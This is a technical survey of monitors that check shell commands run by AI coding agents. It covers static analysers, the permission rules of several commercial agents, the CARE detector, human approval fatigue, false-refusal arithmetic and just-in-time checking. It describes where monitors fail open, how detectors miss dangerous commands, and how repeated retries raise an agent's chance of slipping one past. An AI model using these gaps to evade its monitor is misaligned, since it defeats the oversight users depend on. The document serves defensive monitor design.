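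Arguments are a greater source of doubt. Caruca had tested only 10% of the 666,468 collected calls in their exact form. The figure rises to 97.8% if calls count as equivalent when they differ only in their paths, numbers, strings or number of arguments. Treating such calls as equivalent is reasonable for `rm`, which deletes whatever file the user names. But Lamprou and colleagues point out that it isn't valid for `xargs`, whose arguments name another command to run. A monitor that used these specifications would need a further stated assumption, that commands behave in untested cases as they did in the tests.

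Test runners and build tools are even harder to predict. SaSh and Caruca both describe a command's effects as a function of its name, its arguments and the state of the files. This works well for `rm`, because the arguments specify what it deletes, but not for `pytest tests`, which runs the Python tests in the `tests` folder. Its effects depend on the code in the test files, so, as with `make test`, a monitor that has the exact argument list may still be unable to predict what the command will do.

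A specification that covers every possible set of test files would have to state that the command may do anything the user's account permits. That is sound, but almost any policy would then require the monitor to refuse the command. An empty specification, SaSh's default for unknown commands, treats the test run as harmless. To do better than either, the monitor would have to analyse the tests and the libraries they call. A monitor for a coding agent can't assume that a careful developer has reviewed the tests, since the agent may have just written them.

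SaSh can handle some commands that start other commands. It treats `sudo`, which runs a command with an administrator's rights, as equivalent to the command that follows it. It simulates `xargs` as three runs of the inner command with unknown arguments. In both cases the script includes the inner command's name, whereas a script that calls a test runner gives only the location of the code to be run.

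### Checking the text between commands

The 2025 paper proposed dividing the analysis of shell programs into parts and building a separate tool for each. SaSh covers effects on files. *RT* (Li, Lazarek and colleagues, 2026) addresses another part with a type system for the text in a pipeline, where each command's output becomes the next one's input.

RT gives each command a type with two regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. The first describes the lines the command can safely accept and the second the lines it can produce. For example, `wc -l` counts lines and has the type `.* → [0-9]+`, which means that it accepts any text and outputs digits. For each pair of neighbouring commands, RT checks that

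> lines the first can produce ⊆ lines the second can safely accept.

An algorithm can always settle this for regular expressions of the kind RT uses. Li and colleagues demonstrate it with a pipeline that counts words in a collection of books:

```
find . | grep -E 'book[0-9]+\.txt' | xargs cat
```

The first command lists files, the second keeps those with names like `book1.txt`, and the third prints their contents. This is wrong because `xargs` splits its input at spaces, so it would treat `my book1.txt` as two files. RT finds that `grep` can let through names with spaces and gives an example.

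This check errs toward warning, as a monitor needs to. RT warns unless *every* line the first command might produce is acceptable, whereas SaSh usually warns only if no acceptable outcome remains. For text transformations that regular expressions can't describe exactly, RT uses a larger set that includes all possible outputs. Developers can annotate a script with the input they expect at a given stage. A monitor could use the same mechanism to require that each line reaching `xargs rm` match `\./build/[a-z]+\.tmp`, so that the pipeline can delete only temporary files in one folder. Li and colleagues didn't build such a monitor, and RT doesn't model what commands do to files.

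The guarantee also depends on the types. RT's database covers 71 of the 106 GNU core utilities, the basic commands on most Linux systems. Any command not in the database gets the type `.* → .*`, which Li and colleagues call trivially correct. This is true of the output, since any line the command produces matches `.*`. But the input type means that the command can safely accept anything, which by the paper's definition is sound only if no input makes the command misbehave. A monitor would need to reject all input to such a command by default, until someone had specified what is safe.

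Li and colleagues tested RT on 730 correct programs and 224 with bugs. RT took an average of 0.02 seconds per program, missed 63 of the buggy programs and gave false alarms on 27 correct ones. In 49 of the 63 misses, the pipeline produced output in the wrong format, but RT had no specification of the right one. After the researchers added annotations, RT missed 14 buggy programs and gave 14 false alarms. The remaining misses involved bugs that regular types can't express, such as lines in the wrong order.

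### A proof of over-approximation for Debian scripts

An earlier project, CoLiS, came closer to soundness than SaSh but could analyse fewer programs. In *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages*, Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues (2020) studied the scripts that Debian, a version of Linux, runs when it installs, upgrades or removes software. These scripts run with full administrator rights, so a mistake can delete files that belong to unrelated programs. The October 2019 version of Debian had 28,814 of these scripts in 12,592 packages.

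CoLiS translates each script into a small language with exact rules and then executes the translation symbolically. It represents files as a tree, so it records what each folder contains, unlike SaSh's flat table. Becker and colleagues used automated theorem provers to prove that the symbolic interpreter over-approximates, meaning that its results include every state the translated script can reach within fixed limits on loop repetitions and nested function calls. The interpreter reports execution paths that exceed the loop limit in a separate category. A monitor could refuse any script with a result in that category, so the limit would cause it to refuse some safe scripts rather than miss violations.

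The proof covers only the interpreter. The researchers checked the translation from shell by hand and by comparing results with those of the shell dash. They wrote the command specifications from the POSIX standard and manuals. The model has no file permissions or timestamps, and it assumes that no other process interferes. Becker and colleagues aimed to find bugs partly because they considered a real Unix-like system too complex to describe completely and accurately. One of them, Treinen, told Debian developers in *Towards the Formal Verification of Maintainer Scripts* that automatically verifying all the scripts was "an impossible task".

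The project was useful for finding bugs, though symbolic execution, its most elaborate part, contributed little. Becker and colleagues reported 152 bugs to Debian between 2016 and 2019. Simple checks on the text accounted for 95 violations of Debian's rules, and symbolic execution for five faulty scripts. According to the project's later journal article, *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts in Debian*, developers fixed more than two-thirds of the reported violations.

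SaSh assumes that an unfamiliar command does nothing, and RT assumes that it accepts and produces any text. CoLiS instead stops and records a failure, as a monitor that fails closed would. Its results therefore give a rough idea of how often such a monitor would stop a script. CoLiS translated 77% of the scripts it could parse. Becker and colleagues then tried to run 113,328 scenarios, such as a first installation or the removal of a package, and CoLiS completed 40% of them. Unsupported commands or options caused 71% of the failures, and scripts that CoLiS could not translate caused 28%.

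A monitor that refused every scenario CoLiS could not complete would have refused 60% of all scenarios, almost all of them harmless as far as anyone knows. More specifications would lower that figure, since missing ones caused most of the failures. But Debian's scripts are also unusually easy to analyze. They average 15 lines, none uses recursive functions, and only 3,008 contain a variable whose value changes. Debian's rules fix the arguments each script runs with, so CoLiS can use the actual values of variables where SaSh often has to treat them as unknown.

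## When refusing unclear commands is affordable

Few people would keep using an agent whose monitor refused commands as often as CoLiS failed on Debian's scripts. But unlike an installation script, an agent can respond to a refusal by writing the command differently, and a person or another program can make decisions that the monitor can't. How much failing closed disrupts the agent's work depends on what happens after the monitor finds a command unclear.

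### Deny, ask a person or ask another model

Suppose a reviewer can approve commands whose effects the monitor can't determine. The whole system then allows every command that either the monitor or the reviewer approves. Even if the monitor's approvals are sound, the system is sound only if every command the reviewer approves obeys the policy in every environment the assumptions cover.

If the monitor denies everything in *U*, then *S* is empty and nothing further needs checking. This still assumes that the monitor reliably recognises unclear commands.

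If the monitor refers unclear commands to a person, it stays sound only if that person never approves one that could break the policy. To judge `python build.py`, they would have to read `build.py` and work out what it does, which the monitor has already failed to do. But they usually know what they asked the agent to do and which folders have backups, so they can sometimes settle a case that the monitor can't.

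Asking another language model to judge unclear commands also requires assuming that it approves only commands that obey the given policy. Nobody has proved this of any language model, and Anthropic acknowledges that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate".

| Response to an unclear command | The whole system stays sound if | Cost when the command was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Deny it | the monitor recognises every unclear command | the agent has to find another way |
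| Ask a person | in addition, the person never approves a violation | the person's time and attention |
| Ask another model | in addition, the model never approves a violation | some computation, and a retry if the model refuses |

Products often combine these responses. The user decides in Claude Code's Manual mode, and a classifier decides in auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, a run without an interactive user starts in Manual mode by default, and Claude Code then denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. It also denies an action if the server that should review it returns no verdict.

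### What published rules count as unclear

Several makers of coding agents publish how their monitors check shell commands. Typically, the monitor splits a command into parts and compares each part with a list of rules, but treats some text as too complicated to check this way.

Codex has one of the narrowest definitions of a clear command. According to OpenAI, it splits a script only if the script is a chain of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. Codex splits `git add . && git status` into two commands, so a rule that allows `git add` doesn't approve `git status`. If the script contains a redirection, substitution, variable, wildcard (as in `ls *.txt`) or control structure such as `for`, Codex treats the whole script as a single argument to the shell, and a rule that allows `git add` can't approve any of it. Because word expansion leaves plain words unchanged, this restriction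 gives Codex the exact argument list for every command it splits off.

Claude Code accepts more of the language. In Manual mode, each part of a compound command must match a rule that allows it or belong to a built-in set of read-only commands such as `ls`, `grep` and `wc`. According to Anthropic's documentation of permission rules, wildcards are acceptable if the command stays read-only whatever they expand to. `ls *.ts` runs without a prompt because every flag of `ls` is read-only. `sort *.txt` prompts the user because `sort` has a flag that writes to a file, and the pattern might expand to that flag. Considering every possible expansion is a small over-approximation of the kind a sound monitor needs, since the verdict on `ls *.ts` then holds whatever files are in the folder.

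Some of the rules also take the stricter reading when there are two. If a file path leads through a link, a rule that allows access applies only if both the path and the file it leads to match, while a rule that denies access applies if either does. Claude Code asks the user about any command that it can't fully parse or that is over 10,000 characters. A rule that allows part of such a command doesn't remove the prompt, according to Anthropic's security documentation, although a sandboxed command can run without one.

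GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* is a draft standard for the parser that checks shell commands in software built on GitHub's Copilot assistant. The parser extracts only the names of commands. Consider this loop, which counts the lines in each text file:

```
for f in *.txt; do wc -l "$f"; done
```

The parser splits the text at the semicolons. The first part begins with `for`, which marks a structure and yields no name. In the second part, the parser skips `do` and extracts `wc`. The last part, `done`, yields nothing. The monitor then applies the permission rules for `wc`, the only name extracted. If a command yields several names, the rules must allow all of them. If it yields none, the monitor must refuse the command unless a rule matches its full text exactly.

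Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets users write regular expressions that approve or deny commands. Zed's *Tool Permissions* specifies that the editor checks each command in a chain separately and, by default, asks the user about any command that no pattern matches. *Reject shell substitutions in terminal tool commands*, a note on a change to Zed's code, explains that Zed disallows bare variables such as `$FOO` while such patterns are in force, because a pattern can't match a value that isn't in the text. Salesforce has a related rule for its Agentforce coding agent.

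| Monitor | What counts as unclear | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Codex rules | anything beyond chains of plain words | rules for individual commands can't approve the script |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | text it can't fully parse, very long commands, wildcards that might expand to a dangerous flag | it asks the user |
| GitHub's parser | text that yields no command name | it refuses, unless a rule matches the exact text |
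| Zed with patterns in force | bare variables | it refuses |
| Agentforce | variable expansion or command substitution inside double quotes | it asks the user |

None of these rules makes a monitor sound by itself. An opaque command's name and arguments don't determine what it does, so a user who allows `npm test` is vouching for whatever the tests contain. GitHub warns against treating the parser's output "as proof of command safety". Anthropic similarly warns that a rule denying a program covers the way Claude usually writes the command and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The approvals are sound if the parser is right about what the shell will run and the user has allowed only commands that are harmless in every covered environment.

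Some permission prompts have nothing to do with dynamic features. The documentation of runok, an independent permission tool, gives an example in which Claude Code asked for approval of a `git log` command because of a comment on the line above it, and another in which it asked about a chain of `git log`, `echo` and `git status` because of some quotation marks. The tool's developer had a reason to choose unflattering examples, and Claude Code may have changed since. But a better parser can eliminate such false refusals without making any approval less trustworthy, so fixing them has the least downside.

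### CARE's results as counts

CARE, a three-stage research monitor by Liu and colleagues, estimates how risky a command looks and allows it if the estimate is low enough.

The first stage, canonicalization, rewrites the command in a standard form without running it. For example, it removes an outer call to another shell and simplifies quotation marks. The second stage, attribution, gives the command four scores between 0 and 1. One reflects what the command appears to do, based on a dictionary of program names and flags. Another reflects the file paths it names, with higher scores for writing to a system file than for reading one. The third depends on whether the text matches any of 139 known risky patterns, and the fourth on the command's syntax. CARE adds these up with fixed weights:

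> score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows commands that score below 0.15 and denies those that score 0.35 or more. The third stage, resolution, handles the ones in between. CARE denies some of these immediately, such as those that write to a protected path, and sends the rest to a language model that denies when it is uncertain. In one case the researchers describe, only the command's meaning looked risky, with a score of 0.60. The total was 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18, so CARE consulted the model, which correctly denied the command.

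Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. Most of the dangerous ones came from public collections of simulated attacks. Of the safe ones, 299 came from a collection of commands paired with English descriptions, and 30 were common developer commands. CARE caught 75.91% of the dangerous commands and wrongly refused 0.91% of the safe ones. The table shows these rates, and those of some alternatives, as numbers of commands.

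| Guard | Dangerous commands missed, out of 220 | Safe commands refused, out of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 simple text patterns | 182 | 0 |
| A language model judging every command | 72 | 37 |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's content-safety model | 39 | 151 |
| CARE without the language model | 53 | 6 |
| CARE | 53 | 3 |
| CARE without the language model, threshold lowered from 0.15 to 0.05 | 7 | 86 |

CARE is the best of these guards if missed violations and false refusals both matter, and it takes only 2.3 milliseconds per command on average. But it is a detector rather than a sound monitor. It allows a command unless it finds enough signs of danger, so a parse failure alone doesn't lead it to deny one. A sound monitor would allow a command only if there is reason to believe that the command is harmless.

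Adjusting the threshold doesn't turn a detector into a sound monitor. In the last row of the table, CARE refuses about a quarter of the safe commands and still allows seven dangerous ones, because those seven scored below 0.05. The language model can't correct such misses either, because all 53 commands that CARE missed at its normal settings scored below 0.15, and CARE allowed them without consulting the model.

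The researchers also switched off parts of the second stage, one at a time, in the version without the language model. CARE caught 167 dangerous commands with every part on, 93 without the dictionary of programs and flags, and 161 without the syntax analysis. Its success on this test therefore comes mostly from recognising programs, paths and patterns that its developers had listed in advance, which is how a good detector works. A detector is weakest on commands that resemble nothing on its lists, and a monitor that fails closed would refuse those commands.

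### How well people and models review commands

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its account of how it built auto mode gave an earlier figure of 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in a thousand concerned a dangerous command.

The experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because each tester saw one prompt that was clearly dangerous. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within a session explains only part of the problem. Even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so a monitor that asks less often would help less than one might hope. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they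 may have had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. They were also reviewing for a company that was about to replace manual review as the default.

People do seem to read some requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because users may reject a plan they dislike even if it isn't dangerous. Still, plans concern things that users understand and care about, which shell commands often don't.

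Frequent prompts also lead people to weaken the monitor. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed whole interpreters, such as Python, which it considers "essentially equivalent in practice". A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Auto mode ignores the broad allow rules while it is active. In other modes, a monitor that prompts the user about every unclear command may check very little, because the user has turned off its prompts.

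Models do better than people in these tests, though they also miss violations. In the tester experiment, auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that human reviewers had approved. Letting the reviewers veto commands as well would have stopped only six more, because both allowed the other 110.

Anthropic's earlier tests show the drawback of letting a model overturn refusals. Auto mode first applies a quick filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier re-examines it with more careful reasoning and can allow it.

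| | Quick filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, in 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Leaks of data missed, in 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step prevents about 810 false refusals per 10,000 actions, but it also lets through two to three times as many violations. The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. More analysis of the command would not show whether the user had consented.

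Later tests by the safety company Apollo Research helped the developers improve the classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

CARE's language model had a mixed record as a reviewer. CARE consulted it on 23 of the 549 test commands, and it allowed three harmless commands that CARE would otherwise have refused, and no dangerous ones. The results were worse on 600 commands that the same model had written in response to requests for attacks. Liu and colleagues ran these in a sandbox, where 449 succeeded without a guard. When CARE denied every doubtful command, 224 still succeeded. When it consulted the model about some of the doubtful ones, 315 did. The researchers suggest the model may have approved too many because it was reviewing commands it had written.

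### How refusals add up

Liu and colleagues measured how refusals affect an agent's work by giving an agent 300 harmless tasks, with goals described in English and up to five turns for each. Without a guard, the agent completed 196 tasks (65.33%). With Granite Guardian, the strictest guard in the comparison, it received 529 denials and completed 148 tasks (49.33%), and the average turns per task rose from 1.69 to 2.86. With CARE, it received four denials and completed 196 tasks, as many as without a guard.

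Granite Guardian is a general content-safety model, not a monitor that fails closed on unclear commands, so the test shows the effect of frequent refusals, whatever their cause. When the agent had only one attempt per task, the guard reduced the number of completed tasks by 62. With five turns, the reduction was 48, so further attempts recovered some of the losses, but not most.

For longer sessions, suppose that a monitor wrongly refuses each harmless command with probability *f*, independently of the others. In a session with *n* harmless commands:

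> expected number of false refusals = *n* × *f*
>
> chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A single turn with Codex can contain hundreds of commands, so 300 commands is a realistic length for a busy session. Each cell of the table gives the expected number of false refusals, followed by the chance of at least one.

| False refusal rate | 20 commands | 100 commands | 300 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
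| 0.4%, as in auto mode | 0.1 (8%) | 0.4 (33%) | 1.2 (70%) |
| 0.91%, as in CARE's main test | 0.2 (17%) | 0.9 (60%) | 2.7 (94%) |
| 8.5%, as in auto mode's quick filter alone | 1.7 (83%) | 8.5 (over 99%) | 25.5 (over 99%) |

A refusal rate that looks negligible for one command can make an interruption likely over a session. If a refusal ended the session, a rate of 0.4% would stop about 70% of sessions with 300 commands. The same rate hardly matters if the agent only has to retry once after a refusal.

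The rates are uncertain. CARE's 0.91% comes from only three refusals, so its 95% confidence interval is about 0.3% to 2.6%, or one to eight refusals per 300 commands. In three further tests, CARE refused between 8% and 13% of the harmless commands, or 24 to 39 per 300. The researchers had included many commands in those tests that look dangerous but aren't, so the tests are harder than ordinary work. Agents' commands may be closer to either set.

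Refusals also aren't independent. Granite Guardian denied 44% of commands in the test with one attempt per task. In the five-turn version, which took about 860 turns, it denied about 70% of the commands after the first for each task, assuming that each turn contained one command and that the guard denied first commands at the same 44% rate. When an agent rewrites a refused command to do the same thing, the monitor often refuses it again for the same reason. So for a given rate, false refusals will tend to cluster in a few sessions. A session will be less likely to have one than the table suggests, but the affected sessions will have more of them.

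In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. An agent running only harmless commands would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 commands at a false refusal rate of 0.4%, and after about 235 at 8.5%. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, had at least one block, justified or not, in about 10% of its sessions.

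When dangerous commands are rare, most refusals are mistakes even if the rate of false refusals is low. Liu and colleagues assume in their estimate that one command in 100 is dangerous. At that rate, CARE would rightly block 76 commands in 10,000 and wrongly block 90. If only one in 1,000 were dangerous, it would rightly block about eight and wrongly block 91. A person who reviewed these refusals would find about one real danger in thirteen, and might soon expect every refusal to be a mistake.

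### What makes failing closed cheap

The disruption from failing closed depends first on how often harmless commands contain something the monitor can't resolve. There appears to be no published count of variables, substitutions or other dynamic features in the commands that agents write. In a note on a change to Codex's code, reproduced by the project *Agent IDE*, Hurd writes that one of OpenAI's models from early 2026 "really likes to write complicated shell scripts". Hurd explains that the model was suggesting permission rules that would not have approved its own commands. This is a developer's impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that Codex's strict definition of a clear command excludes much of what that model wrote.

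How often a monitor refuses depends as much on what it counts as unclear as on which commands the agent runs. A monitor that refused only unresolved uses of `eval` would probably refuse little, judging by how rare `eval` is in people's shell scripts. One that treated every variable, wildcard and redirection as unclear would refuse far more, since these are part of ordinary shell use. A monitor can allow some of these commands without guessing, as Claude Code does with `ls *.ts`, by checking whether any possible expansion could do harm.

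A refusal is a minor obstacle if the agent can easily do the same thing with a plainer command that the monitor can analyse. For example, if a monitor refuses `touch "$LOG"` because it can't read the variable, the agent can run `printenv LOG` to get the value, if the variable is available to other programs, and then run `touch` with the actual path. Similarly, it can often replace a loop over three files with three commands.

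An agent can rewrite a refused command more easily if it has the reason for the refusal. runok lets users attach an explanation and a suggested alternative to each rule that denies a command. When Claude Code blocks a command, it gives the agent the reason, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic reports that a false refusal then leads to a single retry, after which the agent "usually finds an alternative path", but gives no figure for how often this happens.

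Rewriting can't help when a command is already plain but its effects depend on code outside it, as with `make test`. A monitor then has to refuse the tests, rely on someone's assurance that they are harmless, or limit what they can do while they run.

Retries are also riskier with a detector than with a sound monitor. A sound monitor allows only commands that obey the policy, however many versions the agent tries. With a detector, each new version gives an agent that is pursuing something harmful another chance to get a dangerous command through. CARE missed 24% of the dangerous commands in its main test. If it missed each version independently with that probability, the chance of it allowing at least one would be 56% after three versions and 75% after five. The real chance is probably lower because the versions would resemble one another, but the added risk is still a good reason to limit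 retries, as auto mode does.

Asking a person is practical only if the person still reads the prompts, and most participants in the tester experiment didn't read them carefully enough. Fewer prompts would probably help somewhat. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, because a command that can't reach anything important doesn't need individual approval. For the remaining prompts, the experiment suggests that designers shouldn't rely on the reviewer to catch what the monitor couldn't analyse.

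The last consideration is how bad a single miss would be. Let *h* be the share of unclear commands that are harmful, *L* the loss from running a harmful one, and *r* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is better on average than allowing if

> *h* × *L* > (1 − *h*) × *r*

Suppose a refusal delays work by one minute, and a harmful command destroys 10,000 minutes of work, or about four working weeks. Refusing unclear commands then saves time overall if more than about one in 10,000 is harmful. If a backup or a sandbox reduces the loss to 100 minutes, refusing saves time only if more than about one in 100 is harmful. The same monitor can therefore be too strict for an agent in a disposable copy of a project and too lenient for one with access to a production database.

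The calculation requires an estimate of *h*, which past sessions can provide only while no attacker influences the agent. This uncertainty is another reason to refuse when the possible loss is severe.

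## Checking commands once the interpreter has expanded them

When a monitor refuses `touch "$LOG"` because it can't read the variable, the shell usually has the value already and is about to use it. A monitor that worked alongside the shell could wait for word expansion and judge the result. For example, this harmless command counts the lines in a folder's text files and saves the counts:

```
wc -l "$DIR"/*.txt > "$OUT"
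```

Suppose that the policy forbids writing outside the project folder, that DIR holds `docs`, and that OUT holds `counts.log`.

| | Before expansion | After expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Program | `wc` | `wc` |
| Files to read | any number of unknown files | `docs/intro.txt` and `docs/setup.txt` |
| File to write | unknown | `counts.log`, in the project folder |
| Sound verdict | refuse | allow |

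A check in advance has to cover every environment in *E*. A later check can observe the shell's current state *s*, such as its variables and current folder, and cover only *E*<sub>*s*</sub>, the environments that match it:

> if the monitor allows *c* in state *s*, then runs(*c*, *e*) ⊆ *P* for every *e* in *E*<sub>*s*</sub>.

This avoids some false refusals without making approvals less reliable, provided the monitor reads the state correctly and the state is still *s* when the command runs.

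Checking after expansion also helps with `eval`. When the shell reaches `eval "$PAGER notes.txt"`, it might expand the string to `less notes.txt`, which the monitor can check like any other command.

### Pausing the shell before each command

In 2021, Greenberg and colleagues proposed Jash, a system that would inspect each shell command as it came in, when the values of its variables were available. They wanted to speed up scripts by splitting work across processors. To do this safely, a tool has to determine which files each command reads and writes and whether it changes anything else. A monitor needs much of the same information.

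PaSh-JIT, which Kallas and colleagues published in 2022, puts this idea into practice ("JIT" stands for "just-in-time"). One of their examples is a script that counts words in a folder of books. Before the script starts, PaSh-JIT replaces each command or pipeline that it might be able to speed up with a call to its own code. The main loop becomes:

```
for input in $(ls "$IN"); do
    source jit.sh "$region10"
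done
```

The variable `region10` identifies the original pipeline, which starts with `cat "$IN/$input"`. The user's ordinary shell runs the modified script. Because `source` runs a file inside the current shell, PaSh-JIT's code can read the current values of `IN` and `input` on each pass through the loop, without having to predict them or modify the shell.

At each of these calls, PaSh-JIT saves the shell's state, including its variables, its settings and whether the last command succeeded. It sends this state and the pipeline to a server process, which expands the words and tries to produce a parallel version. PaSh-JIT then restores the saved state and runs the parallel version, or the original pipeline if the server couldn't produce one.

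Restoring the state can be awkward when a script has set the shell to stop whenever a command fails. PaSh-JIT has to turn this setting off while its own code runs, then turn it back on and restore the last command's exit status without a failure status stopping the script.

Kallas and colleagues compared PaSh-JIT with Bash on 82 real scripts and 408 tests from the official POSIX suite. PaSh-JIT produced the correct output and exit status for every script. It differed from Bash on only two of the tests, where it returned a different error number. A tool can therefore pause a script before most of its commands and leave the script's behaviour almost unchanged.

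PaSh may be less reliable on other people's machines. Nick reported in *Parallelization of shell scripts for 'configure' etc* (2022) that version 0.8 crashed on a script that prepares software for compilation. It also crashed on a redirection whose target was a variable, even when the script would never have run that command. Nick had trouble installing PaSh and thought the installation might have been faulty. A monitor with such a bug would have to refuse any command that made it crash.

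### What PaSh-JIT can expand and what it costs

The server expands words slightly earlier than the shell would, so the expansion must not have side effects. It handles most uses of variables, plain `~` and quotation marks. It stops at `${x=5}`, which may assign a value to x, and it never runs command substitutions. It also stops at some harmless expressions that its developers hadn't needed, such as `$((x + 1))`.

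Kallas and colleagues considered having a second copy of Bash expand each word. This would have been accurate but slow, so they wrote their own expansion routine in under 300 lines of Python. The routine doesn't follow the POSIX standard exactly. For example, POSIX specifies that each command in a pipeline expands its words in its own copy of the shell, whereas PaSh-JIT expands all of them beforehand and simulates the copies. Tests showed no harm from this, but they haven't proved it sound. They suggest using Smoosh's formal semantics for such a proof.

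When the server can't expand or analyse a fragment, PaSh-JIT runs the original. This is the right choice for a tool that speeds up scripts, since the original does what the user asked for, but a monitor that did the same would fail open. During the POSIX tests, the server produced a parallel version for only 713 of 3,304 fragments, or 22%, and PaSh-JIT ran the other 78% as written. A monitor would probably refuse fewer than 78%, because PaSh-JIT also rejects fragments that are clear but unsuitable for parallel work, such as `cd`, and because the POSIX tests concentrate on unusual features.

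To measure the overhead, Kallas and colleagues ran a loop that prints "hi" 100 times. They also switched off PaSh-JIT's optimisations one after another.

| Configuration | Total time | Time per command |
|---|---|---|
| Bash alone | 0.008 s | 0.08 ms |
| PaSh-JIT | 4.7 s | 47 ms |
| without overlapping the work on successive commands | 6.1 s | 61 ms |
| also without a long-running server | 15.4 s | 154 ms |
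| also without its own expansion routine | 59.3 s | 593 ms |

A 47-millisecond delay hardly matters for a single command from an agent, since the model usually takes much longer to write the command, but it adds up in loops. One of the real scripts repeats a short task about 1,000 times and takes 14 seconds in Bash. With PaSh-JIT, it ran at 0.24 times that speed, which works out to about 58 seconds. PaSh-JIT made scripts 5.86 times faster on average across all the benchmarks, but a monitor would add the delay without the speed-up.

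These figures are only a rough guide to the overhead of a monitor, which would check a policy instead of searching for a parallel version. Kallas and colleagues say their design could be used for safety monitoring if the server and the step that inserts the calls were changed, but they didn't build or test such a monitor.

### Leaving a check for code that arrives later

A monitor that waits for every value has to do all its work while the program runs, whereas staged analysis does most of it in advance. Chugh, Meister and colleagues developed staged analysis in *Staged Information Flow for JavaScript* (2009) for web pages that load advertisements and libraries from other companies. Such code could read private data from the page or send the visitor to a malicious site by changing the browser's location bar.

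Their analysis follows information through the code that is already available. It then computes a residual check, a condition that any code arriving later must meet. Here is a simplified illustration:

```
next = "home.html"
eval(ad)
location = next
```

Suppose the policy is that the advertisement must not influence which page the browser opens. The last line copies `next` into `location`, so the advertisement could break the policy by changing either variable. The residual check is that the text in `ad` writes to neither variable. The program runs this check when the text arrives, before evaluating it. If the text contains code that is still unknown, the analysis repeats the process for that code.

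In tests on large real websites, the residual checks were orders of magnitude faster than checking the entire code, and Chugh and colleagues report almost no run-time overhead. The checks are fast because they are syntactic, examining the new code's text without reanalysing the whole program. They are sound only if they recognise every way the new code could write to the protected variables.

Kashyap and colleagues describe another way to divide the work, in which the analysis ignores `eval` at first and updates its conclusions when the new code becomes available. *Static, Staged and Dynamic Flow Analyses for JavaScript* (Jhala, 2010) describes rewriting the program so that it tracks all information flows as it runs, which leaves nothing to analyse beforehand.

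Staged analysis suits web pages because much of the code is available early and many visitors run it. An agent's command is often a single line that runs once, so there is less to gain from analysing it in advance. The method seems more useful when an agent runs a long script or program with a few uses of `eval`. Under this method, the monitor approves the program on condition that any later code passes the residual check. Something inside the interpreter has to enforce that condition, because a monitor that only returns "allow" or "refuse" has finished before `eval` runs.

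### Languages without the hard features

A designer can also change the language so that every program is easier to check. In the 2000s, several companies did this for JavaScript so they could put strangers' advertisements or small applications on their pages. ADsafe, a subset for advertisements, removed `eval`, global variables and most ways of choosing a property by a computed name. An advertising network could then check an advertisement's text before publishing it. Facebook's FBJS instead rewrote applications, adding run-time checks where it wasn't clear from the text which property the program would use. Researchers later found flaws in both systems, so removing the hardest features did not by itself make the checks sound.

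Another possibility is to keep dynamic evaluation but restrict how programs build the code. Lester, Ong and Schaefer (2013), in *Information Flow Analysis for a Dynamically Typed Functional Language with Staged Metaprogramming*, designed a small language called SLamJS that resembles JavaScript but builds code from templates instead of strings. One of their examples imitates a common use of `eval`:

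```
if (...) x = "f"; else x = "g";
eval(x + "()");
```

In JavaScript, an analyser has to work out which strings the program might produce. In SLamJS, the program inserts either `f` or `g` into a template for a function call, and because both are already code, the analyser can follow them without predicting any text. The version Lester and colleagues tested passes a secret value to the chosen function. Neither function uses its argument, so the result doesn't depend on the secret, and the analysis correctly established this.

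Lester and colleagues proved that their analysis never misses a value that can influence the program's result, and checked the main proofs by computer. But SLamJS lacks much of JavaScript, including its exceptions and ordinary loops. To use the method on existing programs, a tool also has to translate string-based `eval` into templates without changing what the program does. *Information flow analysis for a dynamically typed language with staged metaprogramming* (Lester et al.), a later version of the work, adds an automated translation. Shell commands would be harder to translate because the shell processes almost everything as strings.

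For AI agents, CaMeL (2025) combines a restricted language with checks during execution. A language model writes a plan in a subset of Python, and a special interpreter carries it out. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and checks the policy before each call to an outside tool. A plan might look like this:

```
notes = read_file("notes.txt")
send_email("anna@example.com", notes)
```

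When the interpreter reaches the second line, it has the actual recipient and text, along with a record that the text came from `notes.txt`. The policy can therefore allow the email only if Anna may read that file. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary sandbox. If a sandbox permits email, a malicious instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible-looking message.

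The CaMeL paper tests the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as handling email and making bank payments. Agents completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, a drop of about one-twelfth. False refusals may not account for the whole drop, since restricted plans may also make tasks harder for a model to complete. The drop could be larger for coding agents, which need to run arbitrary programs much more often than email agents do.

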